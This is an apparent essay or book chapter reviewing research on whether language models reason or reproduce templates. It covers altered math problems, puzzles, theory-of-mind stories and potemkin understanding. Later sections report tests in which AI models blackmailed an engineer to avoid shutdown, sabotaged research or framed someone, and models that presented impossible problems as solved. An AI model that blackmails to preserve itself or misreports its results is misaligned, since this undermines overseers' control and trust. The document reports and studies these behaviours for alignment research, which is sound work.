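| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names hurt performance less than changing the numbers, and adding the irrelevant clause hurt it most. Several models did no better on problems with the extra clause when the researchers first showed them eight worked solutions to other versions of the same problem, none of which used the clause, though some weaker models improved a good deal. The models that did not improve failed a version of Ryle's test of learning from correction.

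Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and were replicating steps from their training data. The kiwi errors fit that explanation well, because in school problems a remark about some of the items often calls for subtraction. The drops in the column for new names and numbers are much weaker evidence for it.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran that part of the test on 20 of the models. When they accounted for the fact that 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent problems, only eight models showed a statistically significant change. They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. When they adjusted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant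 in four of the eight models.

The eight models did not all fail for the same reason. Phi-2, a small model, showed no significant drop when it wrote a short program and a computer did the calculations, so its difficulty was probably with arithmetic. Gemma-2b recovered when its worked examples listed the known quantities first, which suggests that it had been losing track of what each number referred to. Długosz and colleagues found a better explanation than reliance on learned patterns for all but two models. They did not test the irrelevant clauses, any model with 30 billion or more weights, or any recent model. The lack of a significant drop also does not prove that there was no drop.

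Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the variation in scores between sets of problems as a further sign of fragility. They wrote that nobody would expect so much variation from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics, but they tested no children. Gemma2-9b-it averaged 79.1 per cent over the 50 sets, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. If a pupil had a 79.1 per cent chance of solving each problem, their scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of about 4 points by chance alone, so the model's variation is not further evidence of fragility.

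### Newer models on altered mathematics

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tests models on the same 100 problems with irrelevant information, longer contexts, new formats and new wording. With irrelevant information, performance collapsed only for GPT-4o-mini, the oldest type of model from the table above that is still in the comparison. Stronger models also largely handled changes of format and wording. This is a great improvement on 2024, but the problems and many variants of them have been public for years, so newer models may have trained on them.

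Results vary more between models on harder problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 changes to the text of problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition. Among leading commercial models, accuracy fell by an average of 3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52 per cent for Claude 4.6 Opus. It fell by 47 per cent for Qwen3-30B and 53 per cent for Nemotron-7B, two open models that did well on the unaltered problems. Robustness to odd formatting therefore does not simply increase with general ability. The developers of the three commercial models have all released newer models since.

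*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) likewise reports that frontier models lose accuracy on some altered competition problems. The changes include renamed variables, irrelevant information, typing errors, and expert edits that exploit a problem's unstated assumptions. The published accuracy drops are selected examples, so they show that such weaknesses still exist but not how common they are.

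The amount of reasoning a model does before answering may matter as much as its release date. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), GPT-5 chose moves in positions close to or far from those in its likely training data. At its lowest reasoning setting, it beat random play only in the familiar positions, and it proposed illegal moves in about a third of all positions. Results from that setting are poor evidence of what the model can do when it reasons step by step.

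### Stories about mistaken beliefs

Psychologists test whether children understand other people's beliefs with stories like that of Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. The story is so well known that a model could answer "the basket" just by recognising the story. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman found that GPT-3.5 failed when he made small changes to stories of this kind, such as making the container transparent.

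De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, in case models had trained on his. One comparison tested the same model, Claude, with its reasoning switched on and off. Both versions got full marks on the ordinary Sally-Anne stories. On 14 altered questions, Claude scored 10 with reasoning and 7 without it.

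In one altered story, Jake fills a shoe box with toys, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake then believes the box contains shoes, because he reads the label. When asked why, it corrected its answer, pointing out that Jake had packed the box himself, so it could evidently solve the problem. De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning mostly helps a model find solutions it was already capable of finding, without giving it a new kind of social understanding.

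There were four questions that nearly every model got wrong. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and replied that Adu would look on the chest. But the flower is on top of the suitcase, not inside it, so Adu would presumably see it as soon as he came in. Claude seems to have applied a template for such stories. De Haan and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. They tested only models, so we don't know how many people would also say "on the chest". With so few stories, the three-point difference between the two versions of Claude is suggestive at best.

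### Learning to add from the wrong end

A model's training may explain why it solves familiar sums but fails on altered ones. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers below 1,000, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. People add from the units leftwards because each column may carry into the next. The transformers learned to get the thousands digit right first, then the hundreds, tens and units. They did so even when they had to write the answer backwards, which should have favoured the human order.

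Zhao and colleagues explain this by what a network can learn from one digit at a time. The first number's leading digit helps predict the leading digit of the answer, since a number in the nine hundreds makes a large total more likely. Its last digit does not help predict the last digit of the answer, because the other three numbers are random and every final digit remains equally likely. It does help once the carry is known. If the units column carries 3 to the tens, the four units digits add up to between 30 and 36, and a larger digit in one number makes a larger final digit more likely.

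The mutual information between a lower digit of one number and the matching digit of the answer is zero, but it becomes positive given the carry. To check that the networks depended on this, the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. The networks then failed to learn the lower digits, and their error rate on those digits stayed close to the 90 per cent expected from guessing.

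Learning several things at once also caused interference. A network that learned to sort four numbers sometimes mixed the digits of two of them. Given 6589 and 6682, for example, it might return 6582 and 6689. This happened in 6.6 per cent of cases when the number with the larger hundreds digit had the smaller units digit, as in this example, and in 3.6 per cent when it had the larger units digit. Larger networks, a pretrained model with a billion weights and models trained with written steps did not learn addition in the order that humans do.

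A network that masters digits in an unusual order can still learn to add correctly, so the order doesn't necessarily leave it with a bad method. The sorting results are better evidence of a lasting weakness, but they come from networks of about 10 million weights, similar to the small models that failed when a sum was moved to a different position in the line.

To look for something similar in full-sized language models, Zhao and colleagues lengthened 50 school problems based on GSM8K. In one, Billy's first three customers buy one DVD each, and the researchers added up to six clauses in which further customers buy more. All ten open models they tested, including those trained specially for mathematics, became less accurate as clauses were added. The models often left a term out of the final sum or counted one twice. Zhao and colleagues compare these errors with the blended numbers but acknowledge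 that the mechanisms may differ. The errors also look like ordinary slips in keeping track of a list, which become more likely as the list gets longer.

### Why long tasks fail

Small error rates compound over several steps, as in the linked arithmetic problems that Altabaa and colleagues gave their networks. If each of n independent steps is right with probability p, all of them are right with probability pⁿ. A model that handles each extra clause with 98 per cent accuracy would give about 11 per cent fewer correct answers with six extra clauses (1 − 0.98⁶), without any change in its method.

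The effect is far larger in the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The table shows the chance of an error-free solution at three levels of accuracy.

| Discs | Moves | 99% accurate per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
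| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 1.7% | 66% |

A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves will therefore solve the ten-disc puzzle about 36 per cent of the time. If it makes one mistake in a hundred, its success rate falls from 73 per cent with five discs to almost zero with ten. The model is equally accurate on each move in both puzzles, even though the drop looks like a sudden collapse of reasoning on a graph.

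Researchers can allow for this by converting a success rate S into an accuracy per step, S^(1/n). If that accuracy stays constant as problems grow, accumulating slips explain the decline in success. If it falls, the longer problems pose some additional difficulty, perhaps because a template has reached its limit or because the model has trouble keeping track of a long text. Even a small fall in accuracy per move, from 99.9 to 99.55 per cent, reduces success with ten discs from 36 to 1 per cent. The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent and final, but a model that checks its work can recover from some of them.

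### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple, several of whom had worked on GSM-Symbolic, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles in increasing sizes. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve such problems.

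Alex Lawsen replied within days with three objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with the help of Claude Opus.

- A complete list of moves for a large puzzle can exceed the length a model is allowed to write, and some models explained that they were stopping for this reason.
- Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs of travellers cannot cross under the puzzle's rules in a boat for three, yet the test counted every failure to get them across against the model.
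- When he asked for a short program that would print the moves for a large Tower of Hanoi, instead of the moves themselves, models did well.

The impossible puzzles were a plain error in the test. The limit on length explains failures on the largest towers better than those on middle-sized ones, whose solutions would have fitted. The success with programs suggests that the models had the right procedure and failed to carry it out hundreds of times in a row. But the program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model may have remembered it.

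The calculation in the table weakens the Apple team's argument from the collapse, but does not account for all their evidence. One model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, yet went wrong after about four in a river crossing that needs far fewer moves than the tower, so length cannot explain the difference. The Apple team suggested that larger river crossings were rare in the training data. Alternatively, the river crossing may be harder because a player has to search for each move, whereas a simple rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi. Deciding between these explanations would require an unfamiliar puzzle whose moves are as easy to find as the tower's.

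### What a fair comparison needs

The control that lengthened problems most obviously lack is equal difficulty with the originals, which is hard to achieve even without an added clause. GSM-Symbolic unintentionally used larger numbers than the original problems. An expert's edit that depends on an unstated assumption may make a problem harder for people as well as models.

The simplest remedy is to give both versions to people. If they lose as much accuracy as the model, the drop does not show that the model lacks a skill that people have. This comparison would be especially useful for questions with irrelevant clauses. Teachers rarely put irrelevant facts in a problem, so pupils learn to use every number, and some might also make the mistake of subtracting the small kiwis.

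Contamination can distort the comparison in either direction. Suppose a model can solve 80 per cent of the problems in a public test and has memorised the answers to half of the rest. It will score 90 per cent on the public version and 80 per cent on a fresh one. The 10-point drop is a sign of memorisation, since the model reasons equally well on both versions. If developers later train on published variants, the drop disappears, even though the model may be no better at handling the next kind of change.

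None of these controls helps if the answer key is wrong. A few errors in the key barely matter on an easy test, but on a hard one they can account for most of a strong model's apparent mistakes.

### When the answer key is wrong

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review six widely used physics tests. The physicists examined 308 apparent errors by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. They attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to faulty marking and only 19 to the model. In one case the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the marking program gave it no credit although this equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

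The team corrected or removed the faulty questions and tested the model again.

| Test | Questions before and after | GPT-5.6-Sol before | GPT-5.6-Sol after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| Physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 202 → 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The scores before and after are not strictly comparable because the sets of questions differ. For four of the six tests, the physicists also reviewed only questions on which all the model's attempts had been marked wrong, so they could find correct answers that had been rejected but were unlikely to find wrong answers that a faulty key had accepted. CritPt offers a partial check because the physicists reviewed its questions whether or not the model had failed them. GPT-5.6-Sol already scored 82.6 per cent on 56 questions with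 their original wording when its answers were marked by a different method and with the physicists' own solutions, so easier wording cannot account for most of the increase.

The questions it still missed are more informative about templates than the old scores were. In one, a projectile explodes in flight. Until the first fragment lands, the fragments' centre of mass follows the path the whole projectile would have taken. In all four attempts, the model applied this principle to the fragments' landing places, but fragments can land at different times, so those places do not describe the system at any single moment. In another question, three attempts copied a minus sign from a paper about a related quantity, where it was correct. Ansari and colleagues describe these errors as valid results applied outside their scope, a pattern that hundreds of false errors would have hidden.

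### Altered research problems

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) presented 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some of its conditions so that the old answer no longer applied. A solver had to understand the published method and work out which parts to change, much as a new graduate student might.

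| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which all the other models also failed. The problem was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and it depended partly on a loose reading of the question. The physicists at first thought GPT-6 Astra had got several more problems wrong, but when they checked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every such case the model's answer was right. Its solutions cost less than $3 each on average.

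Some of the weaker models' mistakes clearly came from reusing a familiar solution. One problem concerned black holes in a four-dimensional spacetime but was based on a published calculation in five dimensions, and Gemini and GLM applied the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Even Opus 5.5 once used the starting data from a paper it had found instead of the data the problem specified. It did not make that mistake without web access, so finding a familiar version of the problem seems to have misled it.

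The strongest models did almost as well without web search. Chandra and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. That need not count against their skill, since physicists also remember formulas. The test was whether the models could tell when a remembered formula needed changing, and GPT-6 Astra nearly always could.

Each model attempted the full set only once under each condition, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance. The models also did not attempt the original calculations under the same conditions, so the results don't measure how much the alterations reduced accuracy. For GPT-6 Astra, the reduction on these problems is very unlikely to have been large. But the models could start from the method in a published calculation each time, which they couldn't do on a problem with no familiar version.

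## Stating a principle and acting on it

A language model could learn to state a principle without learning to apply it, like Ryle's boy who can recite the rules of chess but cannot play. This could happen because the model's training text contains definitions of most concepts that people teach. Researchers test for it by asking a model to explain a principle and then giving it tasks that call for the same principle. AI companies face a related choice when they train models to behave well, between teaching rules, examples of good conduct and the reasons behind them.

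### Correct definitions, faulty use

Exams usually work for people because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will reveal the mistake. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether such questions are also a fair test of language models.

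A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions about whether particular uses of a concept are valid, such that any person who answers them all correctly must also answer every other such question correctly. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers the keystone questions correctly but gets others wrong. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

The researchers used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. They then had to classify examples, such as by judging whether two words form a slant rhyme, generate new examples that met extra conditions, and edit existing ones, such as by filling in the missing part of a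 haiku.

GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to supply the last word of the third line in a poem whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether the two words rhyme, it seemed to recognise that they don't.

The *potemkin rate* is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong, counting only the concepts it has defined correctly. Someone tossing a coin would get half the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate on that task to make 1 mean no better than chance:

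potemkin rate = c × (wrong answers / all answers)

where c is 2 for classification and 1 for generation and editing. The overall rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. The models therefore misclassified about 27 per cent of the examples, and got 40 per cent of the generation and editing tasks wrong. In the conference version of the paper, Mancoridis and colleagues printed 0.44 as the overall classification rate, but the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.

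The results varied a good deal by subject. The table gives plain error rates, without the doubling, averaged over the seven models.

| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

### Reading the potemkin rate

The worst results came from generating examples in game theory, where two models failed every task. One task was to construct a three-by-three table of payoffs with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which no player can do better without another doing worse. A person who understands the concept might still need several attempts. The models did far better at making up examples of psychological biases, which doesn't require such trial and error. In game theory, they may have had more trouble constructing the examples than understanding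 the concept, though this doesn't explain the failed rhyme.

The errors in classifying biases may have occurred because the correct labels were debatable. The examples were posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the answer counted as correct was the majority view of three psychologists. A reader could correctly define the spotlight effect as overestimating how much other people notice you and still disagree with the psychologists about whether a particular post shows it.

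*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the study for having no human comparison. Students often memorize definitions that they can't use, and Ryle's boy would pass a test that required only stating the rules of chess. Mancoridis and colleagues published examples of mistakes that they thought no person who understood the concept would make, but did not give the tasks to people. Their results show that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can use a concept, but not how much weaker it is than the same evidence about a student.

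The post also says that doubling the error rates makes them look worse than they are. That is a fair point about classification, but the post also halves the generation and editing rates, which the researchers never doubled. Claude 3.5's published error rate for generating literary examples was 0.42, which matches five errors in 12 tasks but can't be reached by doubling the rate for any whole number of errors in 12.

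Mancoridis and colleagues also had models classify some examples correctly, as well as define the concept, before testing them further. They counted the concept as understood if the model then got ten more classification questions right. Requiring more correct examples first raised the share of concepts that met this standard only modestly. The standard is strict, however, because a model that got each question right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right only 35 per cent of the time.

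A further test measured whether each model's answers were consistent. The model produced examples and non-examples of a concept, then classified them in a separate conversation. The classifications contradicted the earlier answers in 32 per cent of cases for GPT-4o, but in only about 2 per cent for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Some of the inconsistency therefore seems specific to particular models. A model can be consistently wrong, so consistency alone does not show that it understands a concept.

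In the last test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. They also graded versions into which they had tried to introduce a subtle error. The grades differed from what the researchers expected 31 per cent of the time, and here the reasoning models did no better than the others. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer. The researchers call the rate a lower bound on potemkins because a model may also accept its own wrong answers. But the rate also rises when a model tries to spoil a correct answer and makes only a harmless change, which may be an editing mistake rather than a misunderstanding of the concept.

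### The knowing-doing gap

Models can show the same mismatch with procedures, writing out a correct algorithm and then making mistakes when they follow its steps. This failure is known as the knowing-doing gap. In an example from Zhang (2025), *Comprehension Without Competence*, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and that 9.11 − 9.9 is 0.21. The correct difference is −0.79. When Zhang asked how to compare decimals, the model explained that the method is to line up the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right, and it correctly compared the same two numbers as an illustration.

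Researchers had already tried to find out whether models are held back more by missing facts or by missing procedures. Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Cognitive Analysis*, used GPT-4 to split worked solutions into the facts they relied on and a general plan of the steps. They gave one or both to 32 models as hints on 13 sets of questions. If e₀ is a model's error rate without a hint and e₁ its error rate with one, the hint's score is

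(e₀ − e₁) / e₀

or the share of errors that the hint removes. Facts helped more than steps on ten of the 13 sets, including all three levels of a hard mathematics test. Steps helped more on the two sets of elementary arithmetic problems and on one set of common-sense questions. Larger models gained more from both kinds of hint, but the gain from facts grew faster.

Li and colleagues, citing Ryle, describe this as a comparison of knowing-that with knowing-how. But a plan written out in sentences is factual knowledge too. In Ryle's example, a clever chess player teaches his opponent every maxim, and the opponent may still play badly. The experiment compares two kinds of statement, and the model needs know-how to use either. Plans helped only a little on hard mathematics, as one would expect if the models could read a plan but not carry it out. Li and colleagues suggest the same explanation.

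### Is the gap built in?

Zhang argues that the gap comes from the design of language models and the way developers train them, so larger models and better instructions will not close it. The argument has three parts:

1. A model's representation of a symbol blends the contexts in which it has occurred. "9.11" can be a decimal, a date or a version of a program, and version 9.11 comes after version 9.9.
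2. The attention mechanism can pick out the numbers and the operation but cannot produce a new value. Other layers have to do that, and they can only approximate exact operations by fitting patterns.
3. Training rewards a model for predicting text, whether the text describes a procedure or gives the result of one. Nothing in this process makes the description guide the calculation.

The first part is a plausible explanation of the decimal error, since GPT-4o made the same mistake and its justification mentioned software versions. The second part shows less than Zhang claims. No network of fixed size can multiply numbers of every length in a single pass, but a person can't multiply two ten-digit numbers at a glance either, and both can write down intermediate steps. Zhang himself cites a proof that a transformer which writes T intermediate steps can solve any problem that a logic circuit with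 T components can. He thinks written steps work around the limitation without removing it, but by that standard a schoolchild doing long multiplication on paper has the same limitation.

Claude's illustration also counts against the claim that the gap is built in. The same network that answered wrongly compared 9.90 with 9.11 correctly while explaining the method, so it could carry out the procedure. It had failed to start the procedure when asked only for the answer.

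Zhang restricted his analysis to models without tools or written reasoning, and tested mainly LLaMA 2, Claude and GPT-4. He expected reasoning models to face similar constraints but left that to future work. Later results count against that expectation. The specially designed network of Altabaa and colleagues carried out a procedure far beyond its training range, and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the altered physics problems of Chandra and colleagues. Astra's success would be very surprising if models generally could not apply the methods they can describe. This gap still exists in particular cases, but it varies too much with the model and the request to be a fixed consequence of the design.

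### Does running the program count?

A model that can write a correct program can have a computer run the steps instead of following them itself. Lawsen found that this can turn a failure into a success on the Tower of Hanoi. Whether the model then knows how to solve the puzzle depends partly on what counts as the performer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM agent as a language model plus a "harness", the surrounding code that builds its prompts, calls tools and returns their results. The model and harness together can solve the puzzle even if the model alone cannot.

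The combined system can know how to do a task even though it uses a tool. An accountant with a spreadsheet knows how to prepare accounts, and few people would demand that she do the sums in her head. But the tool does not supply the skill, since the computer would run a wrong program just as readily. The know-how lies in choosing a suitable method, writing the program for the case at hand, noticing when the output makes no sense and repairing the program. A model shows little of this when it reproduces a standard program from memory, and much more when it adapts the program to a change in the rules.

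Some tasks also remain difficult when a model can use tools. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026) includes a task in which a model must place two line segments to divide a shape into pieces of specified kinds. One model reasoned correctly from Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces, and placed segments that were individually valid, but the result contained a four-sided piece where the task required a five-sided one. A model can therefore state the relevant theorem and still omit a simple check of the finished drawing. Tools took over some of the calculation, but solutions that worked locally and failed as a whole remained common. The counts of each failure type are only a rough guide, because another language model classified the failures and had to give each one a single label.

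### Slips in newer models

The clearest way to separate knowing a rule from applying it is to give the model the rule. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes tests in which models applied written eligibility rules with exceptions. In one set, all the leading models answered all 43 scenarios correctly. The hardest case outside that set concerned a 59-year-old veteran with 1,000 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrongly found the veteran ineligible in all three attempts, GPT-5-mini was right in one of three, and GPT-5.4 was right every time. On 20 scenarios designed to be difficult, Opus 4.7 failed two, while GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 failed one each.

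These error rates are low, but several results changed when the researchers repeated the tests with the same prompts six weeks later. A person who has learned to apply a rule does not usually lose the ability in that time, although a company may replace or adjust a model. A single score on such a test is therefore a poor guide to how the same product will behave later.

Ansari and colleagues found a related slip among the physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol really did get wrong. One question asked for the sum of the symmetry factors of three diagrams. In all four attempts, the model correctly found the factors to be 48, 16 and 128, so it had all the knowledge it needed to give the correct answer, 192. But it reported the sum of their reciprocals, 35/384. Physicists normally divide each diagram's contribution by its symmetry factor, so the model may have supplied the quantity that usually comes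 next in such calculations.

### What models report about themselves

In the examples so far, the models could describe a method better than they could use it. A model can also use a method better than it can describe it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, added correctly by one method but described a different one. A model that has learned a behaviour can't always describe it.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained copies of the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, a document that sets out how a model should behave. Among other things, the copies learned to prefer American companies and certain cheeses. The reason given for following the rules was that the constitution assigned them in one version, and that they benefited America in another. When the researchers asked the models to explain a choice, those trained on the first version cited their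 constitution, and those trained on the second cited American interests.

These explanations matched the training, but they are weak evidence of self-knowledge because the models had learned from documents and answers based on a constitution that stated the motive. A model could repeat that motive even if it had no effect on the model's behavior. Descriptions that emerge without such instruction are more informative, such as those from the model in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, which had not been trained to describe its decisions.

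Models are less reliable at reporting their own mistakes. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reports on models working in invented physical worlds, such as one where force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. In 22 of 30 trials that contained a failure, the models missed their own mistake. The rate was no lower in the easiest world, but each world had only 6 to 15 of these trials, too few to compare the worlds reliably.

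A model can notice that a routine does not fit a problem and follow the routine anyway. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), eight replies from older and smaller models noted that a problem had no valid solution but still presented it as solved. Five gave numbers for a state that could not exist, such as the forces in a structure under a load that would already have made it collapse. The other three altered the problem to make it solvable. An engineer who read only the final numbers could miss the warning.

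### Teaching good behaviour

Most of the tests above measure ability. Companies that train models to behave well also have to influence which abilities the models use. A model that blackmails someone in a test may be able to refrain, so it fails partly because it is not inclined to. The training experiments are still relevant because they show whether learning to state or explain a principle changes what a model does.

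In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI models faced fictional dilemmas. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preventing such behaviour, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models' main training had ended before Anthropic published the tests, so they could not have learned the scenarios from that publication.

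They first had Claude generate thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, each offering an unethical way to reach a goal, and trained the model on transcripts in which the assistant did not take it. This had surprisingly little effect. They then used similar scenarios but prompted the assistant to discuss its ethics and values as it declined. Finally, they created the *difficult advice* data, in which the user faces the dilemma instead of the assistant, for example a chance to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice.

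The table shows the average rate of misconduct across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are words or fragments of words.

| Training data | Size | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
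| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice data achieved the same result as training on the largest set of similar dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misconduct, whereas training on cases like the test had not reduced misconduct in such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included test-like cases, had a blackmail rate near zero, but this did not carry over to unfamiliar situations, where it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

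The result depended heavily on the content of the advice. A language model had rewritten each answer in the advice data to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent, nearly as high as with no additional training, so the change of roles was not enough by itself. Giving advice also requires applying a principle to a particular person's situation, not just reciting it, so the training may have worked as practice in judgement.

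### Constitutions and stories

A second group of experiments came closer to teaching bare facts. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on invented stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The stories did not deal specifically with blackmail or resemble the tests. Training on a large collection of this material lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. These figures come from a different comparison and are not comparable with those in the table.

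The researchers trace the misconduct to pre-training, in which a language model learns to continue many kinds of text, including science fiction about AI systems that misbehave. In a dramatic situation that its safety training did not cover, the model may continue the scene as such a story would. This fits the finding that misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Documents that describe how Claude behaves change what the model predicts Claude will do, and the model then acts on that prediction.

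If this is correct, a statement can influence a model's conduct more directly than it would a person's. Telling a dishonest man that he is honest would probably not make him so. Training on descriptions did guide action here, which is evidence against the third part of Zhang's argument. However, the documents may have only changed which familiar behaviour the model displayed, rather than teaching it a skill it lacked.

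Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may memorise a constitution without absorbing it. Models trained on documents recalled the constitution's facts better than models trained on conversations, but the advantage was less clear on open-ended questions about values. More varied training also helped. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations reduced misconduct in the dilemmas, even though the tools were no use for the users' requests. Much of the earlier safety training had been plain conversation, and the added descriptions apparently made settings where a model can take actions more familiar.

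Narrow learning remains a problem despite these successes. Jack Lindsey, who also led the study of how Claude adds numbers, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reports that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in a narrow range of contexts. His judgement covers more kinds of training than the experiments of Kutasov and colleagues, which were published partly because they generalised well.

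### Models built to generalise badly

Good results in training can even go with worse behaviour elsewhere. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with small models in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on multiple-choice questions that were identical except for an opening label, either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Half the example answers came from "Alice", who answered A questions correctly and refused B questions, and the rest came from "Bob", who did the opposite. The resulting model answered as each of them about half the time.

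The researchers then rewarded the model for correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 per cent, and accuracy on B fell from 40 per cent to zero. Training on B questions instead had the reverse effect. The A and B questions were the same, so the model still had the knowledge needed to answer B questions, but training had made it answer as Alice nearly every time.

A simple model shows why. Let wᵢ be the probability of answering as character i, rᵢ that character's average reward in training, and J the average reward over both. If the probabilities depend on adjustable scores in the standard way, reinforcement learning changes each character's score at the rate

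wᵢ(rᵢ − J)

Suppose Alice earns 0.6 on A questions and Bob earns 0. With equal probabilities, J is 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Her score keeps rising and his keeps falling until Bob's probability is close to zero. The calculation doesn't include B questions, so Alice's refusal to answer them doesn't lower her score.

The researchers found the same basic pattern in three other models, the largest of which had 27 billion weights. In a version with six kinds of question, training on any three made the model refuse the other three. In another version, with dated questions, training on 2025 questions improved the answers for 2025 but not for 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 questions still did not help with 2027. A company that kept retraining such a model on recent cases would see steady improvement on those cases,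 but the model would still do poorly on the coming year's.

Barzdukas and colleagues designed their models to fail, so the results don't show how often ordinary training has this effect. They do show that a model can have a higher training score and still fail completely on the same questions under another label. They also suggest why training on test-like dilemmas may generalise poorly, since a model can get full reward by behaving well only in situations that look like the test.

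### Firm rules and judgement

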